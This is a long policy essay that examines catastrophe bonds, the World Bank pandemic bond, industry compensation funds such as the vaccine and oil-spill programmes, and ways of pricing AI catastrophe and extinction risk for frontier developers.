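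Catastrophe bond pricing is too coarse for setting a developer's risk charge, because investors would not notice a difference of one risk unit. On a $500 million bond, one unit adds $500 to the yearly expected loss and, if the sponsor pays four times the expected loss, $2,000 to the sponsor's payment.

The spread also depends on the chance that the trigger goes off, which may differ from the chance of the disaster itself.

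### Actual losses or a measured event

Some bonds pay according to the sponsor's actual losses. The payout then fits the damage, but someone has to add up the losses first, and a sponsor that expects investors to pay has less reason to limit its losses. Other bonds have a parametric trigger, which depends on a measurement such as wind speed. Parametric cover can pay quickly. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance pool announced within hours that it would pay, because it needed to know little more than the earthquake's magnitude, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*.

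The weakness of a parametric trigger is basis risk, the gap between the measurement and the real loss. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and the trigger catches only 60% of such disasters but also goes off by mistake in 0.4% of years. The bond still pays out in 1% of years, so investors charge the same as for a perfect trigger, even though the victims get nothing in four disasters out of ten.

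A trigger with a single threshold also gives a sponsor whose losses fall just short a reason to find more damage. If a bond pays all $500 million once losses reach $2 billion, a sponsor with losses of $1.99 billion can gain $500 million by finding another $10 million of damage. Medina and Wei show that if the payout can never rise faster than the loss, a sliding scale is better for a risk-averse sponsor. Such a bond might start to pay at $2 billion and reach the full $500 million at $2.5 billion, so that a $2.2 billion loss would release $200 million. Recent World Bank bonds for Mexico and Chile use stepped or sliding scales.

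### The pandemic bond of 2017

In June 2017, after seeing how slowly money arrived during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank issued the first bonds against pandemics in poor countries (World Bank 2017). The Bank issued the bonds itself instead of using a special purpose vehicle, and added swaps, which transferred the same risks without a bond. Japan and Germany funded the premiums, and any payout would go to the world's poorest countries as grants.

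The table combines figures from the World Bank and from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, an entry in the catastrophe bond directory of Artemis, a trade publication. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate for loans between banks.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | New flu viruses, coronaviruses | Ebola and related viruses, coronaviruses, Lassa, Rift Valley and Crimean-Congo fevers |
| Bonds | $225m | $95m |
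| Swaps | $50m | $55m |
| Coupon | LIBOR + 6.5% | LIBOR + 11.1% |
| Modelled expected loss per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Most a coronavirus could take | 16.67% | 100% |

Investors wanted far more of the bonds than the Bank was selling. During the sale, the price of Class A risk fell to 6.9% a year, from between 7.25% and 8%, although Artemis reports no change in the modelled risk. The final figure is slightly above the coupon's 6.5%, probably because the Bank paid a little less than LIBOR for the use of the money. The spread therefore reflected investor demand as well as risk.

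A payout required several conditions at once. For a coronavirus, the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists these:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases.
- Cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

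### Ebola without a payout, and Covid with a late one

An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo tested the bond in 2018. Artemis reported that Class B investors would lose 30% of their money if confirmed Ebola deaths passed 250, 60% if they passed 750 and all of it if they reached 2,500. Deaths passed 250 that year and had reached almost 1,400 by June 2019, enough for Class B's bonds and swaps to pay $90 million if the outbreak had met the other conditions. But the contract also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in neighbouring Uganda.

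The World Bank's pandemic bond paid nothing for two Congolese outbreaks in 2018 and 2019. The Bank's facility provided $61.4 million for them from a separate cash fund financed by donors.

Covid met the remaining conditions more slowly than the news suggested. For the purposes of the bond, the outbreak began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended in late March. On April 9, the firm that calculated the trigger found that cases in the borrowing countries were not growing fast enough. Artemis suggests that falling case numbers in China, one of those countries, may have held the growth rate down. A second calculation a week later showed that the outbreak had met the growth condition on March 31.

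Class A then paid out $45.84 million and Class B paid out its full $150 million, for a total of $195.84 million. On April 27 the facility divided the money among 64 countries, giving each between $1 million and $15 million. The last of it arrived by the end of September, nine months after the outbreak began.

Bond traders reacted much sooner. By March 2, more than six weeks before the official calculation released any cash, some dealers' price sheets had Class B bonds as low as five cents on the dollar, down from around 50 cents the week before. But prices reflected more than the probability of a payout. Some Class A bonds were down to between 75 and 80 cents, although their holders could lose no more than 17 cents on the dollar to a coronavirus. Sellers in a hurry probably accepted less than the bonds were worth.

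The World Bank dropped its plan for a second bond issue in 2020, let the cover lapse when the bonds matured that July, and closed the whole facility in April 2021.

### Was it a bad idea or a bad contract?

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, thought the pandemic bond scheme was a bad idea and compared it to "me insuring my toaster", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020). The Center for Global Development made the same objection, noting that the scheme cost about $36 million a year to protect the Bank against paying out some $430 million. The Bank's spending had changed by more than that in eight of the previous nine years, and it could easily have borrowed the money when a pandemic came.

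*The devil’s in the detail*, an appraisal of several health-finance schemes, quotes Olga Jonas, another former World Bank economist, as objecting that the World Bank's scheme "waits for people to die". Delay is especially costly in an epidemic. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the cost of responding to the 2014 Ebola outbreak at $5 million in the first month and $490 million a month four months later. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* found that the facility's grants were small and came too late for the first weeks of the response, though it praised how quickly United Nations agencies could use them.

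Defenders point out that the bond did what its contract required. Artemis describes it as a last resort for a crisis so severe that the usual sources of money might be unavailable, and argues that prominent critics misdescribed the trigger. The terms were hard to follow. Even the Bank's evaluators attributed the payout to WHO's declaration of a pandemic, which was not one of the conditions. The Devex opinion article *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* objected to shelving the scheme during a pandemic.

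The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors paid in premiums, but this doesn't show that the bond was good value when it was issued. On the modelled figures, donors could expect about $64 million back over three years, so they paid about 1.7 times the expected loss, which is low for a catastrophe bond. The scheme was expensive mainly because the Bank didn't need the protection.

Meenan argues in *The future of pandemic financing* that the growth condition made the trigger slow and fragile, and that a slightly different path of reported cases might have prevented any payout for Covid. Jonas believed that the designers made payouts less likely in order to attract investors. Meenan doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, since it made the bond harder to understand, but notes that it would have reduced the premiums. A sponsor that wants cheap cover may choose a trigger that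 is rarely met.

### A proposal for AI developers

In an article published in January 2026, Reti and Weil propose that frontier developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Regulators could make a minimum amount of cover a condition of a developer's licence. The coupon would have a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices, so safer developers would pay less. To attract investors, developers would also have to publish data about their risks and accept outside audits.

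Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral each year. They set the coupon at 10% to 14%, which is the expected loss plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

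At the starting size, the reward for safety would be small. A developer that halved its expected loss would save about $5 million a year, compared with $150 million in the earlier example of full insurance against a $300 billion catastrophe. The licence condition wouldn't restrain developers much either. Even if investors demanded 50% a year, $100 million of cover would cost $50 million, or 0.1% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion. With $5 billion of cover across the industry, each of the five developers would pay between $100 million and $140 million a year, and halving the risk would save half of that.

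The assumed expected loss of 2% a year also suggests that these bonds would mostly cover lesser disasters. If every payout took all the collateral, that loss would mean a 2% chance of a payout each year, or 20,000 risk units, while the superforecasters' estimate for mass deaths caused by AI was about 280. Investors might price the risk of a damaging attack on a power grid quite well, but their prices would be little help in estimating the risk of engineered pandemics.

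Investors could trade the bonds every day, so regulators would learn from a sudden fall in the price of one developer's bonds that investors had become worried, sooner than they would from yearly audits and premiums. The pandemic bond gave this kind of early signal in early March 2020.

### What would trigger an AI bond?

Reti and Weil consider three triggers. A court award would match the developer's actual liability, but investors might have to leave their money in the bond for years while the case went on. An index of losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but careful developers would help pay for losses caused by careless ones. A parametric trigger might go off when an AI system, acting by itself, gained access to resources above some threshold.

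A parametric trigger could match the actual harm very poorly. The July attack on Hugging Face might well have set off a trigger based on unauthorised access, though the harm was nowhere near catastrophic. The same bond would pay nothing after a pandemic caused by a terrorist who made a virus with a model's advice, because the model would only have answered questions.

To balance speed and accuracy, Reti and Weil suggest that a measured failure could move the collateral into escrow until a court confirmed liability. This would protect investors from false alarms, but victims would still have to wait for the court, and they would get nothing if the measurement missed a disaster. As Meenan warns about complex triggers generally, every extra condition is another point at which the bond can fail. Designers would have little to copy, since *Designing Trigger Mechanisms*, a study of epidemic finance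 that includes the pandemic bond, found no established standards even for epidemics.

The pandemic bond's trigger at least relied on public WHO figures and an independent firm's calculations, whereas much of the evidence for an AI trigger would be in the developer's own records. The developer would receive the payout, so it might exaggerate an incident. More often, it would probably prefer to hide one, because a $100 million payout is worth little to a company that could face much larger lawsuits.

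Developers would also know more than investors about their own risk before the sale. Investors who couldn't tell a safe developer from a dangerous one would charge both for the average risk, giving the safe one good reason to stay out. Compulsory cover would keep it in the market. The index would also help if it were accurate, but a government could then use it to set a risk charge without paying investors several times the expected loss.

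Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a sale might also fail because nobody understood the trigger. An easy sale does not show that a risk is small, either. The pandemic bond sold easily, although the model behind it gave Class B roughly a one-in-four chance of paying out something within three years.

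### When the disaster also hits the collateral

Covering a single $300 billion catastrophe in full would take more than four times all the money now invested in catastrophe bonds. Much of that money was invested because hurricanes and earthquakes rarely move the stock market, so the bonds make an investor's whole portfolio safer. An AI catastrophe would probably make AI companies' shares fall just as the bondholders lost their principal, so investors would want a higher return.

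Reti and Weil suggest that bondholders could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. This would work for an individual fund, but somebody has to take the other side of the bet, so investors as a whole would still bear the losses on both the bonds and the shares.

A cyberattack that shut down payment systems could keep the collateral from reaching victims when they needed it, and a long pandemic could reduce its value by weakening the governments whose debt the vehicle held. Like insurance and bets, the bonds would be worthless after human extinction. Reti and Weil expect them to make extinction less likely, but only because the same safety practices might prevent both large and small disasters.

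### Cyber catastrophe bonds in 2026

Bonds that cover large cyberattacks are the closest thing on the market to an AI catastrophe bond. Investors bought no new ones in the first eight months of 2026 through the usual route, a private sale to large institutions under the US securities rule 144A. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) attributes this to wider conditions in insurance and reinsurance, and reports that AI risk may become a factor later.

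Older cyber bonds were still outstanding when Anthropic's Claude Mythos models raised fears of more powerful attacks. The investment manager Man Group judged that the bonds' structure would withstand the turbulence (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). This is one investor's assessment of the risk to bondholders' money, not of the risk to the public.

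If AI made large cyberattacks more likely, investors would demand higher spreads on new cyber bonds. The insurers that sponsor the bonds would pay these higher spreads and could pass the cost on to the companies they insure. The developer whose model had made the attacks easier would pay extra only for its own cyber insurance.

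## Compensation funds paid for by the industry

A compensation fund collects a levy from every producer in an industry and pays people injured by the industry's products, without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. An industry that saves its own money this way can avoid paying investors in catastrophe bonds, who expect to earn several times what they are likely to lose.

A compensation fund usually charges every company the same rate for each dose, barrel or dollar of sales, whereas an insurer sets a premium for each client. A careless producer therefore pays the fund as much as a careful one that sells the same amount.

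### Vaccine injuries

In the 1980s, lawsuits drove some vaccine manufacturers out of the American market, and others raised their prices. According to KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986 to keep vaccines available and pay injured people through a less adversarial process.

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program gets its money from a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the government in a special court. An official table lists 14 injuries, the vaccines linked to each, and how soon the first symptom must appear. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) explains that the court presumes the vaccine caused a listed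 injury that appeared in time, unless someone proves another cause. For any other injury, the claimant must prove that the vaccine caused it.

The programme pays medical costs and lost wages without an overall limit, but at most $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. The limit for a death is one fortieth of the $10 million value of a life used earlier. People must apply to the programme before they can sue a manufacturer. They may sue if they reject the result, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

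By August 2026 the programme had compensated 13,310 claims, dismissed 13,360 and paid out about $5.6 billion, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme. A decision takes two to three years on average. About 60% of the compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

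Whether claimants are compensated depends greatly on what officials put in the table. KFF reports that the programme compensated 77% of the claims it decided in the ten years to 2025, up from 28% in the previous ten, and attributes part of the rise to additions to the table, including shoulder injuries from the needle. The table is also open to political pressure. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group, has said he will overhaul the programme. In October 2026 he began an effort to document health problems reported after vaccination, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

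People injured by Covid vaccines have to use a less generous scheme that Congress designed for emergencies. The table draws on KFF, HRSA's programme statistics, HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) and the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025).

| | Routine vaccines | Covid vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Yearly budget from Congress |
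| Deadline for an injury claim | Usually three years from the first symptom | Usually one year from the injection |
| Who decides | A court, with appeals | Health officials, with no review by a court |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Lawyers' fees | Usually paid, even if the claim fails | Not paid |
| Right to sue the manufacturer | Afterwards, within limits | Only for wilful misconduct |
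| Share of decided claims approved | 50% | 1.5% |

By June 2026 people had filed 14,152 claims with the scheme over Covid vaccines and treatments. It had paid 60 of them, and 6,745 were still pending. More than a third of the rejected claims had missed the deadline. The scheme received about 27 times as many claims in response to the pandemic as in its first decade, according to the congressional watchdog GAO.

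Claims could overwhelm a fund for AI in the same way. The routine vaccine programme decided 1,307 claims in the 2025 financial year. At that rate, deciding a million claims after an AI disaster would take 765 years. Officials would have to pay fixed sums to whole groups of victims instead of examining each case.

The vaccine programme kept manufacturers in business, but its tax gives them no reason to make a safer product. The tax is the same on the oral polio vaccine, which can in rare cases cause polio, as on the injected one, which cannot. The United States stopped using the oral vaccine in 2000 because public health officials changed their advice. The 1986 law did include separate safety measures, such as a national system for reporting suspected injuries and a duty on the government to promote safer childhood vaccines.

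### Oil spills

The American oil spill fund leaves more of the bill with whoever caused the harm. Under a law passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, the company responsible must pay for the clean-up and certain damages, up to a cap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the fund can immediately pay for the response and victims' claims, and the government then recovers the money from the spiller. A spiller that has paid more than its cap can ask the fund to refund the difference.

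The cap depends on the type of ship or installation, and it does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or broke safety rules. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, the cap for an offshore rig was $75 million in damages, plus the full cost of the clean-up. BP and the other companies responsible paid about $67 billion. The fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill, so it could have covered only about 2% of that if the companies had been unable to pay.

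The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund held $9.6 billion in September 2024, about 35 years after Congress first taxed oil to pay for it. The tax started at 5 cents a barrel, rose to 9 cents, and lapsed twice. It lapsed again on December 31, 2025, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). According to The Tax Adviser, Congress has revived it before. The fund can operate without the tax for now because it has recently earned more in interest than it has spent.

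Most other countries with busy coasts belong to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds, which collect most of their money after a spill. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The main fund then covers further claims until the total reaches a little under $300 million, and a supplementary fund, which some countries have joined, raises the limit to about $1 billion. To cover a large spill, the funds bill companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in member countries, at the same rate per tonne. Collecting the money after a spill avoids leaving billions of dollars idle, but the limits can be too low. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the main fund at first paid only 15% of each victim's loss because the claims far exceeded the money available.

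None of these levies rewards a careful company. The companies that pay into the international funds mostly don't own the ships, and their bills don't depend on whose ships they use. In the United States, a tax of 9 cents on a $70 barrel adds about 0.1% to the price, which is too little to affect how much oil anyone ships. The 1990 law that made spillers liable also required tankers to switch to double hulls, and those two measures probably did far more for safety than the tax.

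### Making the levy depend on risk

Trout argues that national compensation funds create the worst moral hazard of any kind of insurance and do nothing to reduce harm, citing the American oil fund as an example. He thinks such a fund is reasonable only alongside strict regulation. He is right that the industry levy does nothing to reduce harm, but the moral hazard depends on whether the fund replaces the company's liability or only covers what the company cannot pay.

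The developer in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. The table shows what it would save each year in levies and expected damages by halving that risk.

| Design of the fund | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|
| Flat levy, and victims cannot sue | $0 |
| Flat levy, and the fund recovers up to $1bn from the developer | $0.5m |
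| Flat levy, and the fund recovers everything the developer owns | $50m |
| The same recovery, plus a levy equal to the expected harm it leaves unpaid | $150m |

If the fund can recover everything it pays out from the developer, the developer has as much reason to be careful as it would without a fund, and victims get their money sooner. A low cap on recovery removes almost all of the developer's incentive to be careful. In the last design, the developer pays a levy of $200 million a year. Halving the risk lowers the levy to $100 million and reduces the damages the developer expects to pay by $50 million.

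Congress once varied the vaccine levy by product. The tax began in 1988 at $4.56 for a dose of DTP, the whooping cough combination vaccine involved in many of the early injury claims, and 29 cents for a dose of polio vaccine. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with the flat 75 cents. Even under the old rates, a careful manufacturer paid the same tax per dose as a careless one selling the same type of vaccine.

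Deposit insurance comes closer to a levy adjusted for each company's risk. American banks pay into a fund that protects their depositors, and since 1993 riskier banks have paid a higher rate. But from 1996 to 2006 most banks paid nothing, because the fund had reached its target size. A levy that exists to fill a fund can stop while the danger remains. To deter risk-taking, the levy has to continue after the fund is full, and the government can spend the surplus on something else.

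*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that insurers could set premiums using records of how an AI agent behaved with its users, with discounts for certain safeguards and surcharges for systems with no limits on how far they can drift from their task. A fund could set its levy the same way. These records would help most with common failures. For catastrophes, the fund's officials would face the same problem as a tax office trying to count risk units, and companies would have the same reasons to mislead them.

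### Proposals for AI

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed, no-fault scheme for regulatory sandboxes, modelled on the vaccine programmes. In these sandboxes, companies test new technology under official supervision, with temporary exemptions from some laws. The company currently remains responsible for any harm, but Tran argues that victims often get too little compensation, too late. A sandbox partly meets Trout's condition, since a regulator is already monitoring the product. But if taxpayers rather than developers finance the fund, it subsidises risky tests.

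Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three approaches to harm from AI agents. The stick is ordinary liability. The carrot is immunity from lawsuits for companies that accept measures such as outside audits and disclosure. The net is no-fault compensation, which does away with liability. The vaccine programme combines a net with substantial immunity. For frontier AI, that combination would be dangerous unless audits were good enough to replace the threat of a lawsuit, and current audits are not.

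A less drastic change would keep liability but make it easier to prove. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes growing support among scholars for shifting the burden of proof to developers, for example by presuming that an AI system was defective unless its developer shows otherwise. Victims would get some of the benefit of the vaccine injury table, and the company responsible would still pay.

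Most politicians who want money from AI companies would use it for something other than compensating victims of a catastrophe. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology firms for workers, infrastructure and environmental projects, according to Faivre and Cen. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies (Fortune (2026) describes several such plans). An AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of those shares, so they would be a poor reserve for compensating its victims.

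The chief executive of the French developer Mistral suggested a levy of 1% to 1.5% of revenue from AI models sold in Europe, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*. The levy would support cultural industries, and the companies paying it would gain some legal certainty over copyright.

A levy on revenue, like a tax on sales, would miss models that anyone can download for free. The oil fund has a similar gap. It pays for the cleanup of any kind of oil, but the tax authorities decided in 2011 that crude from oil sands was exempt from the tax that finances it. The gap would be more serious for AI, since free models may be among the most dangerous.

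### How long a $100 billion fund would take to fill

Suppose, for illustration, that five frontier developers each have $50 billion a year in revenue, or $250 billion together. The table shows how long a levy would take to raise $100 billion if the fund paid no claims in the meantime.

| Levy on revenue | Raised in the first year | Years if revenue is constant | Years if the fund also earns 4% interest | Years if revenue grows 20% a year, without interest |
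|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2.5bn | 40 | 24 | 12 |
| 1.5% | $3.75bn | 27 | 19 | 10 |
| 5% | $12.5bn | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 10% | $25bn | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If the $100 billion event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A 1% levy raises $2.5 billion a year. But with constant revenue and no interest, the fund takes 40 years to fill, and the event has about a one-in-three chance of happening before then.

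The government could instead lend the fund the money after a disaster and recover it from the industry. Interest at 4% on $100 billion is $4 billion a year, so a 1% levy on revenue would never repay the loan. Repaying it over 20 years would take about $7.4 billion a year, or 2.9% of revenue. The industry could do this only if it still had that revenue. After a serious catastrophe, governments might shut down the most capable models and customers might abandon the rest, leaving taxpayers with the debt. Price-Anderson's payments from reactor owners and Friedman's shared liability also depend on the surviving companies being able to pay.

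Starting the levy early and letting the fund borrow would reduce the problem, but the levy would still have to be far larger than those on oil and vaccines. The vaccine tax raised $131 million in the 2025 financial year, and at that rate it would take more than 750 years to collect $100 billion.

### Harms that suit a fund

A fund works best for harms that are common, similar to one another and too small to be worth a lawsuit. A table of AI injuries might list money that leaves a customer's account within a day of an AI agent gaining access to it. Officials could write such a rule only after seeing many cases. They would also have to reject unfounded claims. In 2011 and 2012 the vaccine programme dismissed more than 4,300 claims, many of which blamed vaccines for autism, after it found no credible evidence of a link.

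Funds also have the advantage that they can pay victims when AI clearly contributed to a disaster but nobody knows whose AI it was. In the earlier example of a pandemic engineered with one of three equally helpful models, a fund could pay because all three developers had contributed to it. But investigators might never find out whether the attacker used AI at all. Congress could let the fund pay after any engineered pandemic, though developers would then be paying for attacks that involved none of their models.

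Each payment would be small if many people died. At $10 million a life, $100 billion would compensate for 10,000 deaths. At the $250,000 the vaccine programme pays per death, it would cover 400,000 deaths, with nothing left for the injured or for lost income. A fund of this size could help after a disaster that killed thousands of people, but governments would have to provide most of the money after one that killed millions.

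Like insurance, a fund would be useless after human extinction, so money saved for victims would have been better spent on prevention. A fund could make extinction more likely if Congress also gave developers the kind of protection from lawsuits that vaccine manufacturers have, because courts could then no longer award the large damages that Weil proposes for near misses.

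## Whether extinction risk can be priced at all

Insurance, catastrophe bonds and compensation funds all promise money after a disaster, so none of them helps if the disaster is human extinction. It's tempting to conclude that nobody can put a price on that risk. The argument runs as follows:

1. A risk gets its price from people who trade it, or from someone who will pay for the loss.
2. After extinction, nobody can pay or be paid.
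3. So no market can set a price for extinction risk.
4. So nobody can price it.

Nobody can pay or be paid after extinction, which rules out insurance, bonds and ordinary bets on it. But a risk can be priced without a trade or payout after the loss. People already accept money for risks to their own lives, and a roofer who earns an extra $1,000 a year for dangerous work gets that money while alive.

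A government can similarly set a shadow price for extinction, a value for use in decisions when no market supplies one, and charge developers before they train or release a model. The charge of $3.4 billion per risk unit, which counts only American lives, is a shadow price. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also does not rely on a market. It weighs faster growth in consumption against the chance of extinction to find how much risk would be acceptable, and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety.

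### Paying people before the catastrophe

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (writing as So8res, 2023) that AI companies should immediately pay every person they endanger in exchange for taking the risk. Soares thinks even someone who distrusts government should want this, because it is a kind of theft to risk other people's lives when you can't pay for the risk. Each aeroplane flight also endangers the people below, though only slightly, and in principle the airline could pay them a tiny sum.

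One critic objected in the discussion of *Apocalypse insurance* that "if it pays out in advance it isn't insurance." The critic is correct, because the proposal is a risk charge whose revenue goes to the people at risk.

Another critic estimated the expected loss from AI extinction risk, using the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. If the world is worth 20 times its yearly output of roughly $100 trillion, the expected loss is $7.6 trillion, or about $100 billion a year over 77 years. That is $12 a year for each person alive, which the critic called a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. At $10 million a life, the expected loss would be about $490 per person per year.

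Somebody has to choose between these figures and make the companies pay. Soares mentions prediction markets as a way to judge the risk, but as with any other bet on extinction, nobody would be left to collect the winnings. One participant in the discussion worried that officials who could charge people for harm that hadn't happened would abuse the power. Another asked how a body that could force companies to pay would differ from a state. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified and said he did not expect anyone to adopt it. He favours an international shutdown of AI development, enforced by governments.

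Soares would let developers pay partly out of the value their AI creates, which leaves a loophole because they could pay with promises. A critic imagined a company that planned to keep 10% of the universe and leave humanity 90%. It could offer humanity 91% instead, which would be worth far more than $100 billion a year, and count its bill as paid. Nobody would have received anything, and the danger would be the same. A regulator should therefore accept only money that people can spend before the danger arrives.

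A charge deters a developer regardless of who receives the money, but it compensates the people at risk only if the money goes to them. If a government charged a developer $34 billion and spent it on roads, it would not compensate people in other countries who faced the same danger.

### Rewards for exposing dangerous projects

Extinction Bounties, a policy website, proposes fines instead of premiums. The law would forbid dangerous AI development and set a fine to match the expected harm. Whoever first exposed a violation would collect the fine. Developers would have to insure against the fine, so insurers would audit them. The fine would be due once someone proved a violation, before any extinction, while people were still alive to pay and collect it.

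This plan's best feature is that it makes violations harder to hide. Suppose a company secretly trains a model that carries ten units of extinction risk, priced at $3.4 billion each, or $34 billion in total. If inspectors catch one such project in ten, the fine has to be $340 billion to deter the company. If rewards for employees raise the chance of detection to one in two, a fine of $68 billion is enough.

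No insurer could cover even the smaller fine, so insurers would refuse and the developer would have to stop. That may be intended, since the website calls risking humanity a crime and says a fine equal to all the money in the world might be lenient. But it also suggests leaving the definition of prohibited AI a little fuzzy, and an insurer can't judge the chance of an offence without a clear definition. Rewards in the billions would also tempt people to exaggerate violations, or to stop discussing safety problems with colleagues who might report them. A reward of a few million dollars would probably bring most of the benefit.

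### A bet on doom is a loan

Two people can bet on extinction if the one who expects it is paid up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. If AI has not ended the world by 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

At an interest rate of 2% above inflation, a guaranteed $200 in 13 years is worth about $155 today. Promising that payment in exchange for $100 now is a good deal for someone who puts the chance of doom before 2030 above about 35%, and a bad deal for anyone else with access to ordinary credit. The terms of the bet therefore roughly indicate what each side believes.

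However, the bet is effectively a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends, so someone who is merely short of cash might take it too. A borrower who expects doom might also spend everything and be unable to repay the lender. Setting aside $200 as security would remove that risk, but the borrower would lose the benefit of having money to spend before the end.

Small risks would not show up in the terms of such a loan. One risk unit a year should raise the interest rate by 0.0001 percentage points, far less than any lender adds to cover ordinary default.

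### Whether interest rates reveal the risk

Millions of people already make long-term loans, so the interest on those loans might reflect what they expect. This is the argument of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With less saving available, borrowers must offer higher interest. In the simplest version,

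*r* = ρ + *g*/σ.

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't be alive then, and σ measures how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% gives an interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add about one percentage point to the interest rate.

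Some evidence supports the link between survival and saving. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which greatly shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. There is much less evidence about dangers that threaten everyone at once. One study of 19 rich countries in the 1980s suggested that people saved less where they were more afraid of nuclear war, but those countries also differed in many other ways.

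In March 2026 the 30-year interest rate after inflation was 2.75%, the highest in more than 20 years but not unusual historically. Halperin, interviewed for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), took this to mean that investors do not expect explosive economic growth soon. Expecting either explosive growth or extinction would raise the rate, so a high rate would not show which of them investors expected.

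A normal interest rate is some evidence that investors do not expect a 3% chance of extinction every year, but it does not help choose between the forecasts described earlier. The superforecasters' estimate of about 50 risk units a year would raise the rate by 0.005 percentage points, and the AI specialists' estimate of 400 units would raise it by 0.04 points. Interest rates move by more than that for many other reasons.

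Looking at how interest rates respond to AI news might filter out some of those reasons. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner.

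If a change in extinction risk were the explanation, good news about AI progress would have to make investors feel much safer. In a simple model, each release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 percentage points, or 980 risk units. Over 30 releases, the total reduction would be more than 70 times the specialists' estimate of the yearly risk of extinction from AI.

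Andrews and Farboodi also compared the prices of ordinary government bonds and inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not alter the ratio between their prices. The ratio did change for longer-term bonds, so something other than extinction risk must have affected it. They suggest several possibilities, including that AI enriches people who save much of what they gain.

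The link between growth and interest rates is also disputed. In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), advanced AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If that is possible, extinction risk could rise unnoticed while rates fall. Share prices are no easier to interpret, according to Chow and colleagues, because extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth could move their prices either way.

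Even a perfect estimate from bond prices would give only the overall probability of extinction. A regulator would still have to work out how much of that risk each developer was responsible for, and how to value the loss to people who own no bonds.

### People who never agreed

A regulator that can set a price may still have no right to accept payment. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three ways the law protects what people have. Under a property rule, nobody may take something without the owner's agreement. Under a liability rule, others may take it if they pay a price that officials set. If the thing is inalienable, even a willing owner may not sell it.

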